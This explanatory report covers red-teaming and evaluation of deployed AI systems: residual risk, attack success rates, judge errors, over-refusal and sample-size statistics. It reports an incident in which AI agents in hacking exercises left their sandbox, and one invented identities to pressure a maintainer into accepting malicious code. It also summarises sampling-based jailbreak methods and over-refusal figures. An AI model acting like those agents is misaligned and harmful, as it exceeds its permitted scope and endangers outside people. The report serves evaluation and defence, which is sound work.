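# Red-teaming and evaluation as controls on deployed AI systems: measuring failure rates and stating residual risk

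## What is residual risk, and what kind of control is a test?

Organisations that use AI systems, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a hospital with a program that drafts letters, test those systems to learn how often they go wrong. Testers may put a fixed list of questions to the system and score the answers, or they may deliberately try to make it fail, which is called red-teaming. Both methods produce a count of failures, but the bank's managers have to judge how much harm the chatbot may still do with all its filters, human checks and other protections at work. Risk managers call this residual risk.

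Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework's *Executive Summary* (2023) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A failure that ruins someone once a year can therefore carry more risk than one that annoys people daily.

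### Risk before and after controls

Suppose the bank connects a language model, a program that replies to text with text, to its account records and lets customers type questions. The chatbot might tell one customer about another customer's account. The inherent risk of such a disclosure is the risk without any safeguards. According to *Risk Treatment* in the textbook *Information Risk Management*, the purpose of controls is to reduce that risk, ideally to a level the organisation is willing to accept.

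The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Control* entry. This definition is broad enough to include both a piece of software and a policy on what staff may connect to the chatbot. ISO notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", which is the main reason for testing.

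Inherent risk, the "before" figure, is hard to measure for AI. The bank can switch off a filter and measure again, but it can't switch off refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, because the results are stored in the same numerical weights as everything else the model has learned. Anyone who quotes an inherent risk for a language model should state which safeguards they removed to measure it.

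Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied, but NIST defines it inconsistently. *Framing Risk* uses the definition from ISO Guide 73, an older risk vocabulary: "risk remaining after risk treatment". NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists the outcomes organisations should aim for, defines negative residual risks in item MANAGE 1.4 as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose a filter stops nine in ten disclosures. Under the Guide 73 definition, the remaining tenth is residual risk. Read literally, MANAGE 1.4 excludes it because the filter has mitigated that risk. By the same reading, a system with one weak safeguard against each hazard would have no residual risk. NIST is unlikely to have meant this. Adding risks together also requires a common unit, and NIST notes the lack of consensus on how to measure AI risk.

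NIST's *Manage*, the companion guidance to the item, also uses "residual risk" to mean risks that the organisation has chosen to accept or transfer. If the bank insures itself against privacy claims, it reduces its own expected loss but does not help the customer whose balance a stranger has read. Under the guidance, organisations should still disclose accepted and transferred risks to whoever buys or uses the system next.

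The Guide 73 wording is the one to keep because it covers both the hazards that no control addresses and the failures that get past a control. The three definitions in NIST's glossary entry *residual risk*, which come from its security and risk publications, all describe what remains after measures, countermeasures or responses. ISO has since withdrawn Guide 73 (ISO, 2009), and a newer vocabulary exists, published in Britain as BSI's *BS ISO 31073* (2022), but NIST's framework still uses the old definition.

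### Testing as a detective control

Controls differ in when they act. A glossary hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer defines a "countermeasure" as something that eliminates or prevents a threat, minimises its harm, or discovers and reports it so that someone can correct it. This definition gives three familiar types of control.

- A preventive control stops the failure from happening. The bank might give the chatbot access only to the records of the customer who has logged in.
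- A detective control reveals that a failure has happened or could happen. A program that scans finished conversations for account numbers and alerts a member of staff is one.
- A corrective control limits or repairs the damage. The bank might take the chatbot offline and go back to last month's version, the sort of mechanism NIST has in mind when it tells organisations to be ready to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a misbehaving system.

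A component can do more than one of these jobs. An output filter detects a bad answer, and if it also withholds the answer, from the customer's point of view it has prevented the failure.

A test is a detective control. It prevents nothing by itself: after 2,000 test conversations the chatbot is exactly as likely to disclose an account balance as it was before. *Information Risk Management* makes the general point that some controls monitor a risk without modifying it, and that the risk changes only if the monitoring turns up something unexpected. Even then a person has to act, by repairing the filter, narrowing the chatbot's access or cancelling the launch. (How often people do so, and whether the repair works, is a matter of evidence.)

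Tests are also unusual controls, because much of what they measure is how well other controls work. NIST wants organisations to assess the effectiveness of existing controls regularly, and to test AI systems both before deployment and during operation. If nobody has tested a filter, its effect is unknown, and a bank that subtracts an assumed effect from the inherent risk is guessing at the residual risk.

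### What auditors can teach, and where the comparison ends

Auditors of company accounts have a formula for checks that miss things. Audit risk, under the international auditing standard ISA 200, is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter. The usual decomposition is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

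Inherent risk is the chance that an error arises, given the nature of the business. It is higher where customers pay in cash than where they pay by cheque. Control risk is the chance that the company's internal controls fail to prevent the error or to catch and correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss the error.

To illustrate with invented numbers for the chatbot, there is an 80% chance that the bare model has a serious fault, a 50% chance that the bank's safeguards fail to contain such a fault, and a 25% chance that the testers miss a fault that gets through. The chance that a serious fault gets past both the safeguards and the testers is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. An auditor can do little about the first two factors but quite a lot about the third, so weak controls call for a more thorough audit. The same reasoning applies to AI with little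 change.

Detection risk in chatbot testing can also be split into sampling error and non-sampling error. Testers may never type the request that triggers the fault, which is sampling error, or they may type it and then score the chatbot's answer as harmless, which is non-sampling error. More trials reduce only sampling error.

The 10% is the chance that a serious fault exists *and* the testers miss it. A manager with a clean test report wants a different figure, the chance that a fault exists *given* that the testers found none. Before the test, the chance of an uncontained fault was 40%. If the testers raise no false alarms, a clean report means either that they missed a fault (10%) or that there was none (60%). The chance of a fault after a clean report is therefore 10 out of 70, or about 14%.

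The comparison fails in several places. Audit risk, which some accounts of auditing call "residual risk", is the risk of a wrong opinion, and the formula has no term for how much harm follows. An auditor also examines a past year's accounts, while the bank's testers have to predict what next month's customers will type, and some of those customers may look for whatever the testers overlooked. Estimating the factors separately is also unsafe. If the filter and the program that scores the test are similar language models, they may well miss the same bad answers, and the real detection risk is then higher than it looked when the bank checked the scoring program on its own.

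The most serious difference is that accounts either contain a material misstatement or do not, while a language model may fail only some of the time. It usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the thousandth time. With enough effort, somebody can usually find a question that gets a harmful answer, so it is more useful to know how often the system fails, and under what conditions, than whether it can fail.

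### Evaluation and red-teaming

An evaluation is a planned test that scores a model or system against stated criteria, though usage varies. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks presented to a model. A footnote adds that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. In an outline for a future standard, NIST plans to distinguish evaluation from testing. When it published its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on what testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean.

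*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

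A benchmark, in the narrower sense, is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring. Anyone can rerun it later or on another model and compare the results, and the number of trials is always known. But it can only find the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. In open-ended red-teaming, testers follow up whatever looks promising, so they may find a failure that nobody had listed. However, because they choose each attempt based on the last, the share of attempts that succeed depends as much on the testers as on the system. The categories also overlap, since a program that sends a model a fixed list of forbidden requests and counts refusals is a benchmark that many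 people would call red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the field has not agreed on what red-teaming covers, and that much of what AI companies call red-teaming has lost its older purpose of questioning a plan's assumptions before anyone builds anything.

In a pilot, NIST (2025) ran three kinds of test on the same applications. Each application did one or more of three jobs: planning a trip, discussing a television series without spoilers, and suggesting meals that fit a diet. For each job, testers gave the application a short fixed list of prompts, red-teamers tried to make it break its rules, and ordinary users tried it in realistic conditions, which NIST calls field testing. NIST then combined annotators' labels with the human testers' impressions into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The table gives NIST's example scores for three applications, each on a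 different job.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another. Within each row, though, the worst score came from a different kind of test. The travel planner would have looked nearly faultless if it had been tested only on fixed prompts. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, perhaps because some of them were already awkward (one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better"). These are example scores from a small pilot with three to eight fixed prompts per job, not failure rates, but they are still decent evidence that one kind of test cannot stand in for another.

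### What the test is a test of

A model is the trained program alone, while a deployed system also includes its instructions, tools, data, filters and users. NIST's pilot tested applications, but much published testing concerns models, which Majumdar and colleagues regard as the main weakness of current red-teaming. Two banks can build chatbots on the same model and face quite different risks if one chatbot can only quote opening hours and the other can move money. The model's developer often does not know about either use, as NIST points out, and the banks may not recognise risks that their own use creates. A developer's test report is therefore evidence about one component of the deployed system. It can overstate the system's risk if the bank has added good filters, or understate it if the bank has added access to accounts.

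A capability test measures what a model can do, and a safeguard test measures how well its protections stop people from getting harmful help or actions out of it. These affect different parts of the risk. If a model cannot write working attack software, the inherent risk of that misuse is low however weak its filters are; if it can, the risk depends almost entirely on the safeguards. A refusal is the result being measured in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides what the model can do, so the network's guidance allows evaluators to adjust prompts to reduce refusals. The network also distinguishes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The bank needs these too, because many disclosures will happen without an attacker.

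### From a count to a decision

Suppose the bank's testers hold 2,000 conversations with the finished chatbot and 4 of them end in a disclosure. Someone had to decide what counts as one trial and what counts as a disclosure, and a person or a program had to judge each conversation. The estimated failure rate is 0.2%, but a second batch of 2,000 could easily have produced two failures or seven. The bank then has to use this result to estimate the failure rate in real use, where customers write differently from testers and a few are hostile. NIST cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation.

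If the rate does hold and the chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, the bank should expect about 200 disclosures a month. Their severity depends on whether the chatbot discloses a first name or a full statement. The managers need both the number and the severity to compare the residual risk with what they are prepared to tolerate. NIST's voluntary framework recommends this comparison, and some laws now require it, but NIST does not prescribe the tolerance. The managers may mitigate the risk further, transfer it, avoid it by withdrawing the chatbot, or accept it. Earlier errors affect whichever choice they make. For example, if the judge overlooked half the disclosures in the test, the managers are basing their decision on 200 disclosures a month when the true figure is 400.

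## What exactly does a failure rate count?

The bank's testers counted 4 disclosures in 2,000 conversations and reported a failure rate of 0.2%. A second team could test the same chatbot in the same week and report 2%, with neither team making a mistake. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers try to cause the harm, how they score the answers, what kind of attacker they assume and how they draw their sample.

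A failure rate therefore means very little until the testers state five things. The bank's might read like this.

- The failure: the chatbot shows a customer any detail of someone else's account. If the bank decided that a first name alone did not count, the rate would fall.
- The trial unit: one whole conversation, however many messages it contains.
- The source of the trials: conversations that staff made up while playing customers, not a sample of what customers really typed.
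- The system configuration: the finished chatbot in its August version, with the output filter on.
- The judge: a second language model that reads each conversation and marks it as a disclosure or not.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Much of the published evidence on failures comes as attack success rates, which people use to rank models, safeguards and attack methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by six Microsoft researchers, argues that many of these rankings do not follow from the numbers. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates the views of the whole electorate. A tester sends a hundred requests to learn how the system would respond to the wider set of attacks they represent.

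Chouldechova and colleagues define what a failure rate estimates by specifying a threat model with three parts. The success criteria determine which answers an ideal expert would count as failures. The distribution of goals describes what attackers ask for and how often, since a list made up mostly of requests for phishing emails represents different attackers from a list about weapons. The conditions are the attackers' resources and information, and the limits on what they may do. The failure rate estimates the probability that an attacker under those conditions achieves a goal drawn at random from the distribution, as judged by the success criteria. Testers only approximate this probability, because they use a fallible judge in place of the ideal expert and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution.

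On this account, two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate is a sound measurement of its own quantity. The researchers call the first requirement conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity. They compare a failure of coherence to a drug trial that sets two-year survival on a new treatment against three-year survival on the old one. A larger trial would not help, because the two figures would still cover different periods.

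Chouldechova and colleagues found an unfair comparison in a well-known paper on attacks. In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared two methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. For the older method, they altered the wording of each request and took a single response. For their own, they kept the wording and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, drawing 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model then chose the most promising response, and they counted a success if the judge accepted it. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 98%. So 89% is roughly how often the best of 392 tries succeeds, while 31% is how often one try succeeds. A fairer comparison would have given the older method 392 tries as well.

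The Microsoft team then reran part of the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random word-choice settings. The success rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily as word choice became more random. Most of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from how the original team counted successes.

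They made a similar check on a large study by Chu and colleagues (2024), who had tested 17 attack methods on 160 requests. Sent unaltered and only once, these requests had succeeded against the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each, with word choice set to be very random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but the gap between a sophisticated attack and plain repetition looks small. (The way failure rates climb with an attacker's effort is a large subject in itself.)

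The same 160 requests also illustrate a failure of measurement validity. Chu and colleagues wrote them to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, yet one asks for tips on using adult dating apps and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. In some categories, between 80% and 94% of the unaltered requests succeeded. Such a rate may depend more on how many of the requests were harmless than on how safe the model is.

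### Prompts, responses and runs

Changing what counts as one trial can change a failure rate several-fold, even when the test results stay the same. In 2023, the AI developer Anthropic reported testing its model Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, some of which used tricks already circulating online. According to the technology site Gizmodo, the model gave a response that the developers considered harmful in four cases. That is a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt.

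Because answers vary, testers often draw several responses to each prompt. Five responses to each of the 328 prompts would give 1,640 responses. If four prompts (1.2%) produced at least one harmful response each, the total number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 4 (0.24%) to 20 (1.2%). The rate per response is the chance that someone who sends one of these prompts once gets a harmful answer. The rate per prompt is the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer within five tries, so it is always at least as high as the rate per response. Both are legitimate, but a reader who sees "1.2%" without the unit can't tell which risk it measures.

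The choice is harder for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, because a single trial can contain hundreds of actions. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in which agents left the exercise and targeted real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

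Those 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so 8% of runs had at least one unsanctioned action. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16 unsanctioned actions per run, which is easy to misread as "16% of runs". The share of runs with an unsanctioned action also differed widely between models. It was 9 of 43 (21%) for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models combined.

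The number of actions also does not reliably indicate the number of separate failures. AISI states that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The runs were not fully independent either, because an agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Statistical methods that treat the runs as independent would understate the uncertainty in the 8% figure.

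The 122 runs came from an evaluation that AISI investigated because its security staff had noticed odd network traffic, not from a study designed to measure how often agents attack outsiders. Choosing a set of runs because something went wrong in it tends to exaggerate the failure rate. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and the rate across all of them could be considerably lower, or higher if the audit finds much that went unnoticed.

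The configuration was also unusual, because AISI wanted to see the most the models could do and so allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without this fault. A company that uses the same models with their filters on shouldn't take the 8% as its own rate, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

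Ordinary configurations matter for the same reason. On its transparency pages, Anthropic reports one Claude Sonnet 5.5 result separately for claude.ai, its chat service, where standing instructions direct the model to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. Neither the claude.ai figure nor the other one describes a bank's chatbot that runs on the same model with the bank's own instructions.

### When the judge is wrong

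A million conversations are too many for people to read, so testers usually have a program judge them. For the honesty tests on those same pages, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Any such judge will miss some real failures and flag some acceptable answers. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, so a judge with 90% sensitivity misses one real failure in ten. Its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes, so a judge with 99% specificity wrongly flags one acceptable answer in a hundred.

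The rate that the judge reports mixes the real failures it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show how judges distort attack success rates. Rearranged, it gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

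If the bank's judge has the error rates just given and flags 2% of responses, the numerator is 0.02 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89. The true rate is therefore about 1.1%, little more than half the flagged rate.

That error is tolerable, and the formula corrects it. The problem is much worse when failures are rare. The table shows how this judge would classify a million responses at true failure rates of 1.1% and 1 in 10,000.

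| Per million responses | True rate 1.1% | True rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 11,236 | 100 |
| Real failures that the judge flags | 10,112 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,888 | 9,999 |
| Rate that the judge reports | 2.0% | 1.009% |
| False alarms as a share of all flags | 49% | 99% |

The judge's failure rate in the right-hand column is a hundred times too high, and 99 of every 100 responses the judge flags are fine. It would have reported a rate of 1.000% even for a system that never failed.

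The formula still recovers the right answer from 1.009%, but only if the bank knows the specificity almost perfectly. If the true specificity is 99.0% and staff estimate it at 99.1%, the corrected rate is 0.12%, twelve times too high; if they estimate it at 98.9%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a very large set of human-labelled answers. For rare failures it is more practical to have a person read everything the judge flags. In the example this means reading 10,089 responses to find 90 real failures, then dividing 90 by the 90% sensitivity to allow for the 10 that the judge missed.

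### Eight judges on the same answers

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing which answers are failures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers decide this by reviewing 76 papers on red-teaming language models, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the program that judged the answers.

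The team then ran eight judges from the reviewed papers on the same set of answers. To get the answers, they sent 520 harmful requests to each of two Meta models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, under two kinds of attack. For one of the attacks, the lead author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. The judges' figures for a single model under that attack ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

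This table shows rates calculated from the misses and false alarms that Wan and colleagues report for four judges. The simplest judge looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts any response without one as a success. The other three are classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench benchmark's classifier, and OpenAI's moderation tool.

| Judge | Successes caught, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
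|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 85% | 97.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 94% | 98.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 56% | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | 45 | 27% | 95.5% | 5.6% |

Of the four judges, OpenAI's moderation tool had the overall rate closest to the human figure of 4.6%, because its misses and false alarms happened to roughly cancel out. It caught only 13 of the 48 successes. A bank that chose a judge only by comparing its overall rate with a human's would have picked the worst of the four.

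Some of the disagreement is plain error. The moderation tool, which receives only the response, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Other disagreements reflect different ideas of failure. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier passed it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could hurt anyone, two questions that judges tend to combine. Their own labelling rule also combined them. For weapons or hacking, it counted any steps the model supplied as a failure, even if they would not work, but it counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm.

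The rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored each response from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. A language model given written criteria and required to answer yes or no matched the human labels most closely, with an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A single person assigned those labels using a rule the team wrote after a pilot, so they are a clear reference point but not a definitive judgment of what is harmful.

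A judge's errors also depend on which model it is judging. By the human labels, the two Llama models were about equally vulnerable, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. (The HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.) In the published counts, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 against Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged 11 Llama 2 responses and 34 Llama 3 responses as successes, and nearly all of these were refusals.

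The correction formula does not solve this problem if it uses average error rates. With the overall sensitivity and specificity of OpenAI's tool, the formula changes Llama 3's figure from 7.7% to 14% and Llama 2's from 3.5% to roughly minus 5%. Both results are further from the human labels than the uncorrected figures. The formula works only when the bank has measured the judge's errors on the system it is testing, under the same kind of attack.

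Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this kind of breakdown, and add that statisticians already have methods for errors that differ between groups. In their illustration, two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other because it overcounts failures in the first and undercounts them in the second. They also cite real results, published by Andriushchenko and colleagues in 2024, in which the choice of judge changed which of two Anthropic models looked safer. A judge that followed fixed rules put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put them at 64% and 36%.

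A bank that wants a usable correction therefore needs to label a random sample of its own chatbot's answers, including many that the judge passed, because flagged answers alone can't show how many failures the judge missed. It also needs to repeat the labelling when the model or the filter changes. This is tedious, and in the papers that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, researchers rarely assessed their judges separately for each model.

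### Refusing legitimate requests

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless and can also do harm, for example by blocking a customer's report of a stolen card because it contains the word "stolen". A second failure rate, called over-refusal, is therefore needed to measure the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. It requires a separate set of trials, because a list of attacks contains no legitimate requests.

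Reducing the rate at which harmful requests get through tends to increase the rate at which harmless ones are blocked. In its 2026 account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the requests that its filters are meant to stop. The filters also block requests inside this margin, some of which are harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its other models, accepting more wrongly blocked requests in return for more assurance that harmful ones would not get through. If a developer reports only that attacks now succeed less often, readers can't tell whether the safeguard has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or is merely stricter.

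Reporting both correct and incorrect refusals usually shows whether a system got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only applied a stricter threshold. In a 2024 addendum to the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the older Claude 3 Opus on two public datasets and found more correct refusals and fewer incorrect ones. A stricter threshold alone could not have produced that result. In Anthropic's 2025 work on filters called constitutional classifiers, the prototype refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then reported that an updated version was similarly robust on synthetic tests, with a 0.38% increase in refusal rates. If that means 0.38 percentage points, it comes to 380 extra refusals in every 100,000 requests, which the bank can weigh against the disclosures that a similar filter would prevent.

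Over-refusal rates depend on definitions and judges as much as attack success rates do. Testers have to decide which requests are legitimate and whether a partial answer with a warning counts as a refusal. They can classify the same request differently. Answering the question about dating apps in Chu and colleagues' list counts as a successful attack, but if another tester put it on a list of ordinary questions, declining it would count as over-refusal.

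## How much can a limited number of tests show about rare failures?

Even with a perfect judge, the bank's count of 4 disclosures in 2,000 conversations would depend partly on chance, so the managers need to know how far the true failure rate could be from 0.2%. The standard way to estimate this from a count of failures is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval after the two statisticians who published it in 1934.

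The upper end of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which 2,000 conversations would produce 4 or fewer disclosures only 2.5% of the time, which is 0.51%. The lower end is the rate at which they would produce 4 or more disclosures only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.055%. At 100,000 conversations a month, the bank should prepare for about 55 to 510 disclosures.

The "95%" means that if the bank repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A smaller test gives a wider interval. Anthropic reported 4 harmful cases in 328 prompts for Claude 2, and Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from that result.

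### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the bank repairs the fault behind the four disclosures and runs 2,000 new conversations, none of which ends in a disclosure. The estimated failure rate is now zero, but the true rate may still be higher. The bank still needs to know how high the true rate could be without making zero disclosures in 2,000 conversations a surprising result.

If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance that n conversations all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper confidence bound:

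p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 2,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.15%, so the result is still compatible with 150 disclosures a month. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. For 520 clean trials, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. These bounds are one-sided, with the whole 5% at the upper end. The upper end of a two-sided interval would be about 3.7/n. If the judge misses one failure in ten, the bound rises by a ninth.

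The same formula gives the chance that a faulty system passes without a single failure, which Kaur calls false certification.

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |

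A chatbot that fails once in a thousand conversations would pass a 520-trial test more often than not. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, the bank needs 299 trials if the true failure rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%, or about ten times as many trials for a failure that is ten times rarer.

### Trials that resemble one another

These figures assume that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. The bank's staff might have written 80 situations, such as a lost card or a disputed payment, and worded each one 25 ways. If the chatbot handles one lost-card conversation correctly, it will probably handle most of the other 24 correctly too, so the 25 conversations provide less information than 25 independent trials would.

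Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, normally between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). With 25 conversations per situation and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The bank's 2,000 conversations then provide as much information as about 588 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 0.15% to about 0.51%. If the correlation were 1, they would provide only as much information as 80 independent conversations, one per situation, and the bound would be 3.7%.

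Kaur warns that dividing the number of trials in this way is only a rough correction, and recommends a statistical model that lets the failure rate vary between groups. But any positive correlation makes a false pass more likely than the table shows. The bank cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every group has the same result. It has to use an earlier test that did contain failures, or assume a pessimistic value.

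Repeated responses to one prompt also form groups. Anthropic drew five responses to each Claude 2 prompt, and in one of the four harmful cases about half the sampled responses went wrong. Treating every response as independent would have made the test look far more informative than it was.

### Comparing two systems takes far more trials

Suppose a supplier claims that its new filter would halve the bank's disclosure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The bank needs 299 clean conversations to rule out a rate of 1% for a single chatbot. To check the supplier's claim, it has to run the chatbot with each filter and compare the counts. In 299 conversations with each, it should expect about three disclosures with the old filter and one or two with the new one. With numbers that small, the better filter could easily produce more disclosures in the test.

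The probability that a test detects a real difference is its statistical power. For an 80% chance of detecting this halving, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, Kaur calculates that the bank needs about 3,679 conversations with each filter. It would then expect about 37 disclosures against 18, a gap that chance seldom produces. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would need about 37,000 conversations with each. (These figures assume two separate samples. Fewer trials are enough if both versions receive the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.)

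Most public test suites are too small to reliably distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.5% of the time. Kaur simulated how often eight suites would detect this difference, using only their sizes and ignoring differences in what they measure. A test with 520 prompts would detect it 22.6% of the time, and the largest suite, with 2,100 items, would do so 59.3% of the time. A developer who reports "no significant difference" between two models on a test of either size has therefore not shown that they are equally safe.

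### How far a clean result should change the odds

An upper bound shows which failure rates remain plausible, but not how much more confident the managers should be after a clean test. Kaur's July 2026 paper addresses that question. It has a single author and has not been peer-reviewed, but the mathematics is elementary, Kaur claims no novelty for it, and anyone with a calculator can check the results.

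Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the system has an unacceptable failure rate, and that it has an acceptable one, which in most of the examples is half as high. The likelihood ratio shows how much a clean result changes the odds between them:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − unacceptable rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 520 clean trials give a ratio of 0.07. A manager who began with even odds should then put the chance of the unacceptable rate at 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 trials give a ratio of 0.77, and the manager's estimate should fall only from 50% to 44%.

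The largest acceptable ratio depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that the managers initially consider the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. They should release it only if the test lowers the odds that it is unsafe to 1:100 or less. That takes 915 clean trials if the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

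Turned around, the formula gives the lowest failure rate that a fixed budget of N trials can address:

lowest rate ≈ ln(required change in the odds) / [N × (1 − r)]

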